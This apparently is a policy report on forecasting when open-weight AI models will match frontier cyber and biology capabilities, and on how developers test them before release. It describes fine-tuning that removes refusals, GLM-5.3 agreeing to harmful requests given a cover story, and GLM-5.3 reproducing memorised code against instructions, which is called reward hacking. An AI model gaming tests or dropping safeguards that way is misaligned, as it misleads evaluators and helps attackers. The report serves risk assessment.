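Biology-specific systems are strong where the general models in the laboratory trial were weak. Hong and colleagues say that Biomni Lab, a newer system of this kind, makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. General models can also operate specialist software. UK AISI found in 2025 that this could cut some DNA design work from weeks to days, although the models still had trouble completing a design from start to finish. A general model that is a year behind may therefore be more useful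 in biology than its rank suggests if its user combines it with a good specialised tool. Users still need training to know what to ask of the tool and how to judge the result, so people who have some training again benefit more.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove its hazardous knowledge. A developer can instead remove hazardous texts from the training data, so the model never learns what is in them. For open-weight models, this is one of the few precautions that can be built into the weights.

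Evidence that filtering training data works is still limited. UK AISI has seen early signs that removing certain sources can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. It is equally uncertain how long the protection lasts, because a model can learn the missing material from further training or find it in documents that a user supplies. The protection should therefore last longest for knowledge that is rare and hard to assemble, and do little for facts found in any textbook.

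Deciding what to remove is difficult because vaccine researchers and attackers use the same knowledge. Most VCT questions test knowledge that an ordinary virologist would find useful. A filter broad enough to lower a model's VCT score substantially would probably also make the model worse for legitimate work, and developers who compete on scientific ability have little reason to accept that.

Not every developer of a strong open-weight model has tried to filter dangerous biology out of its training data. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from Beam's training data, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future. Beam's scores are consistent with this. A well-targeted filter should weaken a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens without affecting its general molecular biology, but Beam came first of 13 models on the pathogen test and eighth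 on the molecular biology test. Its lead on the pathogen test was tiny, so the ranking shows only that nothing had weakened the model's knowledge of pathogens.

A filter also limits only the model it is applied to. Thirteen open-weight models already score above the expert reference on the pathogen test. Filtering a new release therefore reduces the capabilities available to attackers only if the unfiltered model would have been better at hazardous biology than every model already published.

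## Forecasting when a trailing model will cross a threshold

Developers and governments decide on restrictions before trailing models catch up, so they have to estimate how much time a restriction will give defenders. The simplest estimate adds the usual lag to the date on which a frontier model crossed the threshold. Forecasters can also project a trailing model's general score and use it to estimate the model's chance of succeeding at the dangerous task, or extrapolate from smaller and earlier models. With any method, they need to say in advance which test result would count as crossing the threshold. Otherwise people can disagree about whether a new model fulfilled the forecast, as they did over Mythos Preview.

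### Adding the usual lag

A forecaster can estimate when a trailing model will cross a threshold by adding the shortest and longest past lags, preferably from tests of the same skill, to the date a frontier model crossed it. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly four to eight months in 2026, so if a frontier model crossed a threshold in January, the forecast for open-weight models would be May to September. The calculation requires no access to the trailing model, but it can't give a date for biological capabilities because nobody has published a lag for them.

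The starting date depends on which version of the frontier model a trailing model must match. After testing a newer version of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that its estimate of the frontier can change with later versions of the same model.

Most published lags also count back from a trailing model, whereas a forecast counts forward from a frontier model. The two agree if the frontier rises steadily. But if a frontier model is *J* months ahead of the trend, and followers keep to their own trend at a lag of *L* months, the wait is

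*L* + *J*.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. Adding this lead, *J*, to a lag of four to seven months gives a forecast that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. Using both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for *J*, three to 13 months, widens the forecast to between November 2026 and December 2027. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits in August 2026. On that measure, adding *J* made the forecast worse because GLM-5.3 also jumped ahead of the trend.

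### Converting a general score into a chance of success

The next method starts from a general score *S*, such as the ECI. If *d* is the score at which a model succeeds at the dangerous task half the time, the chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*S* − *d*))),

where *a* is the steepness of the curve, or how sharply success rises with the score. Evaluators estimate *a* and *d* from models they have already tested on the task. The forecaster chooses the success rate that counts as crossing and solves for the score it requires:

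*S* = *d* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*a*.

The last step is to extend the trend in the follower's past scores until it reaches that level. UK AISI and CAISI used the same kind of curve to compare Kimi K3's cyber ability with that of other models.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A developer's best open-weight model scores 150 on 1 January, and its successors gain one point a month. The dangerous task has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.25. The January model succeeds 1/(1 + exp(2.5)) of the time, or about 8%. The forecast date depends on how reliable the model has to be:

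| Success rate that counts as crossing | Score needed | Months from 1 January | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 154.5 | 4.5 | Mid-May |
| 50% | 160.0 | 10.0 | Early November |
| 80% | 165.5 | 15.5 | Mid-April of the next year |

An attacker who can try many targets may need only a 20% success rate, so the earliest date may matter most. The inputs are also uncertain. If the difficulty is between 157 and 163 and the follower gains 0.8 to 1.4 points a month, the follower could reach a 50% success rate in anywhere from five to 16 months.

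Estimating *d* is hardest when it would be most useful, before any model succeeds regularly. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. On the invented curve, a model with a 26% success rate would be only about four months from succeeding half the time.

Some tests also have a ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch scales the scores to a maximum of 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all tasks but 27% of those that are probably possible. A forecaster who ignores the ceiling will underestimate how close strong models are to mastering the task.

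The curve also depends on the harness used. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes the security company Semgrep's tests of how well models find web applications that fail to check whether a user may see a record. The score combined how many real flaws a model found with how many of its reports were right. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a bare prompt, while the best Claude model in Anthropic's own programming tool scored 37%. In a harness Semgrep built for the task, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. A better harness could therefore push a trailing model over a threshold with no change in its general score.

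### Where the general score misled

Kimi K3's general score would have been easy to predict, since thezvi noted that its preliminary ECI fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3 was far behind in both cybersecurity and mathematics, which could not have been predicted from the general score.

GLM-5.2, with an ECI of 152.0, scored 24% on ExploitBench, and K3, with an ECI of 157.3, scored 32%. A logistic curve through those two points has a steepness of about 0.075 and a difficulty of about 167. On that curve, a model would need an ECI of nearly 170 to reach the 54.4% that Z.ai later reported for GLM-5.3. That is 12 points above K3, or more than ten months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, but GLM-5.3 appeared four weeks after K3.

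Two points are too few for a reliable fit, ExploitBench gives partial credit, and Z.ai ran its model in different software, but these problems alone can't explain such a large error. Z.ai had trained its model for cyber work, so its exploit-building improved much faster than a general score would suggest. A cyber index would avoid some of this error, but calculating one requires cyber results, which usually aren't available until the model is released.

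### Predicting from smaller or earlier models

A developer can sometimes estimate what a model will do before training it. Among models built to the same recipe, general ability tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The developer fits a line to the smaller models, extends it to the planned one, and uses a logistic curve to convert the predicted ability into a success rate.

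*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that forecasters could predict a model's performance from published scores instead of training a new series of models. The paper reduced the results of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures of ability. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into ability, but the relationship between ability and performance on harder tasks was similar across families. Weaker models' results on simple tests could predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools.

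Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to later agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, by the beginning of 2026. In CAISI's tests of models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and Mythos Preview 89.6%, so the forecast was close but somewhat early. They also made forecasts for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. It can no longer separate the best models because, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview essentially reached the maximum score.

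The Lyptus time horizons allow a rough test on The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The Decoder gives GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, a horizon of 3.1 or 10.5 hours, depending on the token budget. If horizons keep doubling every 5.7 months, the frontier should get from *H* hours to 20 after

5.7 × log₂(20/*H*) months.

That is about 15 months from the smaller-budget horizon, which gives a date of May 2027, and about five months from the larger-budget horizon, which gives July 2026. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts in May 2026, using up to 100 million tokens, so the larger-budget forecast was two months too late and the smaller-budget forecast was a year too late. In the same study, open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months, which is exactly one doubling time, so the larger-budget forecast for them is January 2027. By July 2026, K3 had completed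 the attack in one of ten attempts.

These methods work best if the new model differs from the old ones mainly in size. GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model, so a forecast based on pre-training computation would have predicted no change. Earlier failures can also reveal very little, because a curve fitted only to zeros cannot predict when a model will start to succeed. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with hardened defences and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

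Recording partial progress as well as full completions helps with forecasting. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 completed none of its attempts and K3 completed one in ten, but GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and K3 reached step 17.

### How the forecasts about Mythos Preview turned out

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to release a model with similar cyber capabilities in six to 18 months, Axios reported. SC Media later reported that Anthropic expected "many other companies" to do so in six to 12 months. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quoted an estimate from Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind the leading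 systems.

| Forecast | Window | Closest match by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: another company in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | GPT-5.5 after 16 days on a simulated network; GPT-5.6 after about three months on ExploitBench | Too late |
| Reports, April: OpenAI about six months behind | About October 2026 | The same two models | Too late |
| Anthropic, by July: many companies in 6 to 12 months | January to July 2027, if counted from July | OpenAI and Z.ai, on exploit tests | Still open |
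| Strait, June: open models 5 to 7 months behind | September to November 2026, if counted from April | GLM-5.3's weights, late August, on browser exploits | Slightly late on exploits, unsettled on longer attacks |

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than Anthropic estimated, but how much sooner depends on the test. In April, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. It also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles. By those measures, OpenAI matched the model within weeks. But GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI therefore caught up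 at building exploits about three months after Mythos Preview was announced, which is half of Anthropic's shortest estimate.

Anthropic probably couldn't see how far OpenAI had got. The model OpenAI released 16 days later must have been nearly finished when Anthropic made its forecast.

Strait's estimate was more accurate. It described the current gap, so converting it to a date means adding it to 7 April, when Mythos Preview was announced. This gives a range of 7 September to 7 November. If near-equality on browser exploits counts as a match, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview by the time its weights were released, about ten days before the start of that range.

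GLM-5.3 may not have caught up at all on broader measures, because Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag. Mythos Preview completed an average of 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios from the company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of 13 Irregular scenarios, according to The Straits Times, so its average success rate can't have been higher than 23%. If the two sets of scenarios were equally hard, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview.

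In July, AISI warned that past lags did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such jumps. That warning was sound given the evidence at the time. Z.ai later repeated much of the exploit-building jump at about the usual lag, but one case can't establish that trailing developers will usually do so.

Confident statements about current models quickly went out of date. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of Semgrep, told SC Media in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. He was right about the models available then, but GLM-5.3 appeared the following month. In the same article, another executive, Srinivas Mukkamala, claimed that this month's frontier becomes open-weight in "a few weeks", which is much shorter than any measured lag in cyber capabilities.

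### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Adding four to eight months gives January to May 2027 for the first open-weight model with comparable cyber ability. That range depends on several assumptions:

- Astra crossed the threshold around 1 September. OpenAI had been unable to rule this out on 7 August, so the ability may be somewhat older.
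- Followers need about as long to reach Critical ability as they needed for easier skills. Most of the measured lags come from tests with known flaws or undefended networks, whereas the Critical definition requires success against hardened targets.
- Astra is not far ahead of the cyber trend. If it is three months ahead and followers keep to their own trend, the range moves to April to August 2027.
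- Followers keep improving at about their recent pace. If the lag grew to nine months, as one projection for Chinese developers has it, the match would come in June 2027.
- At least one developer publishes the weights of such a model soon after finishing it.

News up to early December neither confirms nor rules out the early end of the range. In November, WIRED reported on tests by the evaluation company Vals, according to Mediafax. A DeepSeek model with downloadable weights met 73% of the objectives on two simulated company networks, and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

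These tests don't show that DeepSeek has matched Astra, though the gap looks small. The tests used a different OpenAI model, and a model can meet many objectives on a simulated network without being able to find unknown flaws in hardened software.

Zero Energy comes closer to the Critical definition because the models had to work out new techniques to get past its defences, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. If an open-weight model solved it in most runs under the same conditions, that would be good evidence that it had matched those models. Help Net Security reports results only for OpenAI's models. A typical GPT-6 Astra success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The later GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a trailing model that matches GPT-6 Astra next spring will still be well behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

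Even that result would not show whether a follower had reached Critical. AISI had switched off one standard Windows protection, nobody was watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### How much confidence the range deserves

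The cyber lags for 2026 come from only three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Suppose the next model's lag is equally likely to take any place in order of length among them. With *n* past lags, the chance that it is shorter or longer than all of them is

2/(*n* + 1),

or one half when *n* is three. General lags from other models add some information, and the range for Astra is slightly wider than the cyber lags alone. January to May 2027 still deserves only a little better than even odds. A single date in March would hide this.

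For defenders, preparing too late also does more harm than preparing too early. A hospital that finishes its updates in January loses little if a trailing model doesn't catch up until June, but one that plans for June could be exposed for months if the model catches up in January. Defenders should therefore plan for the early end of the forecast range, while a government judging whether a restriction was worthwhile needs the whole range.

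A jump at the frontier can make the forecast too early or too late. Followers could take until well after May to match Astra's cyber skills if those skills depend on a method they can't reproduce. They could match them before May if the main obstacle was not knowing that such training would work, since OpenAI's announcement has already shown that it does.

A model may have a dangerous ability before anyone can download it, because developers can delay publishing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay. A longer delay at one company might change little if others publish. For example, if four hypothetical developers reach the threshold and each has an independent 50% chance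 of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. But the decisions may not be independent, since a Chinese government rule against publishing such models could stop most of the leading open-weight developers at once. The forecast would then be wrong even if their models had the ability by the predicted date.

A narrow specialised model could arrive before the range begins. A company could train an existing model on exploitation alone, and its general score would not reflect the added capability. The product might also be a system of several models. SC Media mentions Tulongfeng, a multi-agent system from the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, whose founder calls it "China's version of Mythos". That claim is only marketing until someone tests it, but an index that ranks individual models could miss such a system.

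## Testing a trailing model before release

A developer about to publish a model's weights can test the model itself, whereas forecasters have to guess at models that don't exist yet. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer's last chance to act on the results is before release.

Testing only the version the developer plans to publish can badly understate the danger. That version will refuse many harmful requests, but people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes, or train it further in a dangerous skill. An evaluator therefore needs to test the most dangerous version a misuser could realistically make. The usual method is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further to see how dangerous it can become.

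### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed published example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model as shipped did not reach the company's warning levels for High capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI then examined whether an adversary could train it to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

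Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to answer these questions in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train an existing model further but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To play the attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few outsiders could match. They trained one copy of the model on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles, and made sure neither refused requests. OpenAI did not publish either copy.

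The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below High. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the fine-tuned model could do

The released gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned copy scored above the experts' reference score of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model could answer these questions.

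The biology results were as follows:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Lower | Clearly above all three |
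| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The model was weakest at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. Because published protocols might have been in the models' training data, the team built TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that scientists had carried out themselves and were not available online.

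The study also gives some evidence on leaving biological material out of training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving. This suggests that reducing such material does little, but the study did not test removing it altogether.

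Further training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The second copy practised on 264 hacking puzzles and then scored slightly higher on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. All the models failed every time on simulated networks unless they received hints.

Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. None of the several other methods the team tried raised the cyber scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker could make that many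 attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

### The decision and its weak points

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would advance the capabilities of open models, found that at least one existing open-weight model came close to it on most biology tests, and published the weights.

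The second answer may have depended on timing, since gpt-oss might have looked like more of an advance a few weeks earlier. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

The comparison was also uneven, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other open-weight models might have done better with the same treatment. The comparison therefore overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, and correcting for this would strengthen the case for release.

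The answer to the first question is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their harness was simple, and their practice set contained no unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with better data might have made the model more capable. In biology, the fine-tuned model was also only slightly below High. It was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, and when OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the company said earlier models were already on the verge of High.

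Even the assumption about the attacker's budget is debatable. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at a plausible rental price of $2 an hour. That is within the attacker's budget in the study. A lack of expertise was therefore the main thing keeping this attacker from building a similar model, and that expertise may become less scarce as methods spread.

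OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method. SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. As a result, it added both the test with unpublished protocols and more training data on finding errors in experiments.

The study's description of the attacker was a strength. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. He proposes that they specify six things in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers most of these, but it gives no time limit and doesn't specify how much biology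 the eventual user knows. The High threshold concerns novices, who couldn't have done this training themselves but could use a modified model shared by someone more skilled.

### What has changed since August 2025

Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High capability threshold if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. That has not clearly happened with small models. But GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. A developer that applied the same caution to GLM-5.2 could hardly have justified releasing it with the reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

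The finding that cyber training adds little is also out of date. Z.ai more than doubled its reported ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. One likely reason is that newer models are better at the general skills gpt-oss lacked, such as managing a long task, so they gain more from specialised practice. An evaluator who skipped cyber fine-tuning today because of the 2025 result could miss a large increase in capability.

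### Testing too early a version

Developers often give evaluators an unfinished version (a checkpoint) so that testing can begin before training ends, but the final model may be considerably better. Some outsiders tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was only about level with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimates of how far each model was ahead of the cyber trend suggest that those tests understated the cyber capabilities of the version Anthropic gave its partners in April by about four months of progress, though the margins of error are wide.

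An error of that size matters for a trailing model, because four months is also the shortest of the main recent estimates of how far trailing models lag the frontier in cyber capabilities. A model four months behind could look eight months behind, and its developer might conclude that it was safe to publish.

OpenAI tested a nearly final checkpoint of gpt-oss and reported that the finished model had similar capabilities. Testing a nearly final checkpoint is reasonable if the last stage of training changes little, but the evaluator should confirm this by repeating some of the tests on the final weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can later check that the published file is identical to the one the evaluators tested.

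### Testing with too little effort

A weak harness also makes a model look safer than it is. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS ran GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 inside its own system, which guides the model through workflows based on the methods of its attack specialists. On CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws, its scores were much higher than those Z.ai reported for the same models:

| Set-up | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Difference |
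|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 77.2% | 84.5% | 7.3 points |
| NSFOCUS | 93.6% | 95.0% | 1.4 points |

GLM-5.2 did better in NSFOCUS's system than the newer GLM-5.3 did in Z.ai's. If these figures are right, much of the ability was already available in June to anyone with a good enough harness, and publishing GLM-5.3 added less than Z.ai's own scores indicate. Weak elicitation can therefore distort estimates of both what a new model can do and what it adds.

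NSFOCUS sells this system, so its figures need independent confirmation. Epoch AI also estimates that about 5% of CyberGym tasks are described too vaguely to solve properly, which would make 95% close to the maximum score. Two models scoring near that maximum will look alike even if one is better. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Z.ai's set-up left some of GLM-5.2's ability unused than that the two models are equal.

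### Counting memory as skill

Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. A model that remembers the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

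Some of the 80% of successes that involved remembered code might have happened without it. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Suppose a model succeeds in half its runs and memory contributes to 80% of those successes. Without memory, its success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, because nobody knows how many of the affected runs would have succeeded anyway.

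Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, because the code is already in the model. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite instructions not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets the expected result by breaking a rule the test depends on.

Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their individual scores. Some of the ability is also real, because attackers often target popular open-source software and a model that knows the code well will be more useful to them. But memorising a clean version helps much less with a flaw that has been in the program from the start, because no clean version exists.

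The 80% figure applies only to the flaw-finding test. Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios from CyScenarioBench, which require a model to choose a path, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from an initial foothold in an application to internal services and coordinated work across several machines.

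Open-weight models have improved quickly on these scenarios. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one, and two months later GLM-5.3 completed three, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have completed none, although Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as strong at shorter technical tasks. Closed models are still well ahead. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 scenarios, though in a somewhat different test.

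### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, a trailing developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The company said the model had become better than expected at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it wanted time to test the model with selected security partners and strengthen the safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's article *GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai delayed only the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists paid access through Z.ai's own service as available at launch. This distinction was sensible because Z.ai could monitor its service and block customers who misused it. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

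Outsiders know little about what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains benchmark scores and detailed notes on how the company ran each test, but it doesn't report what the partners found in the safety evaluation, whether Z.ai changed the model as a result, or what finding would have stopped the release. It also doesn't mention any worst-case fine-tuning. The Next Web had earlier reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so there was no public threshold to judge the release decision against.

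Later tests suggest that any strengthening of the model's refusals had limited effect. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 using the published weights, the model refused none of the offensive tasks. Anthropic found that it refused openly harmful requests but agreed to many of them when they came with a cover story.

The licence also requires some companies that sell access to the model to have a safety review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a certain level, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This could improve safety at large hosting companies, but it does not affect a criminal group that runs the model on its own hardware.

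The delay still had some value, because it gave the partners time to look for flaws and it set a precedent for other Chinese developers. But it isn't evidence that the release was safe. To provide that evidence, Z.ai would have had to publish a study like OpenAI's gpt-oss study, with an assumed attacker, a threshold and the results after further training.

### Fixed thresholds and marginal risk

Once the tests are complete, the developer needs a rule for deciding what to do with the result. Let *A* be the new model's ability after worst-case fine-tuning, *T* a capability threshold, and *B* the ability of the best model that attackers can already use. A fixed-threshold rule restricts the model if

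*A* ≥ *T*.

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A marginal rule restricts the model only if it adds more than some tolerated amount *m*:

*A* − *B* > *m*.

The two rules agree about a model like gpt-oss but disagree in other situations:

| New open-weight model | Fixed threshold | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold and about level with existing open models | Publish | Publish |
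| Just over the threshold and slightly better than existing open models | Restrict | Publish |
| Over the threshold and no better than an existing open model | Restrict | Publish |
| Below the threshold and far better than existing open models | Publish | Restrict |

The main objection to the marginal rule, which also applies to Reflection AI's rating of Beam, is that danger can rise without limit in small steps, since each release raises *B* for the next one. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. If the tolerated increase were 10 points, the rule would have allowed K3 and restricted GLM-5.3. But if other developers had published models that scored 40% and 47% in between, it would have allowed GLM-5.3 too, even though the model's ability would be the same. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk considerable weight in assessing gpt-oss, but they say developers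 should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any obvious jump.

Defenders of the marginal rule reply that restricting a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equally capable one. This is correct when the two models are interchangeable, because a restriction would then deprive honest users of a useful tool while attackers used the other model. But two models with the same score may not be interchangeable. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory. A model with the same cyber score that ran on a home computer would show no marginal risk on a benchmark, yet far more people could use it. Wallace and colleagues also mention that models may differ in how easy they are to train further and how often they make things up.

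The reply also depends on choosing the right comparison. A closed model with working safeguards doesn't give attackers what an open one does, so counting it in *B* makes a release look safer than it is. An evaluator who fine-tunes the new model but not the existing ones will overstate the risk. Zhang points out that developers often lack a shared baseline for such comparisons, which makes claims about marginal risk hard to check.

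Measuring every release against a fixed date rather than the latest model would remove the problem of small steps. With GLM-5.2's 24.4% as the permanent baseline and a total allowance of 10 points, the rule would permit the release of K3 but not of the hypothetical model at 40%. The marginal rule would then effectively be a fixed threshold of 34.4%.

Combining the two rules makes more sense than using either alone. The first open-weight model to cross a threshold changes what everyone can do, so developers should apply the fixed threshold to that release, however small the step. Marginal risk is the better guide for later models of about the same ability, provided it includes cost and ease of use. On this view, restricting another model equal to GLM-5.3 at building browser exploits would now prevent little harm. The fixed threshold would still apply to the first open-weight model with Critical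 ability in cybersecurity, even if it were only slightly better than the model before it.

### How current rules treat trailing and open models

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a formal rule for trailing models. It helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Models above that threshold are not exempt even if they trail the frontier or their developers publish the weights.

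The code allows less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different ways it could cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. Unlike a marginal rule, this allows no real increase in risk, so danger can't build up through a series of small steps.

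An open-weight model would have trouble qualifying by comparison with a closed one, even if it scored lower on every test. The closed model may be safe only because its service is monitored, and the open model would lack that monitoring. For trailing models, the code's weak point is that it relies on quick benchmarks, since a model with modest scores may still improve greatly with further training.

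OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses fixed thresholds. For open weights, the gpt-oss model card adds that testing should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. A High rating would make an open release very hard to justify. However, the April 2025 version of the framework also contains a marginal rule, which lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A careless open-weight release by another developer could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken the protections on a closed frontier model.

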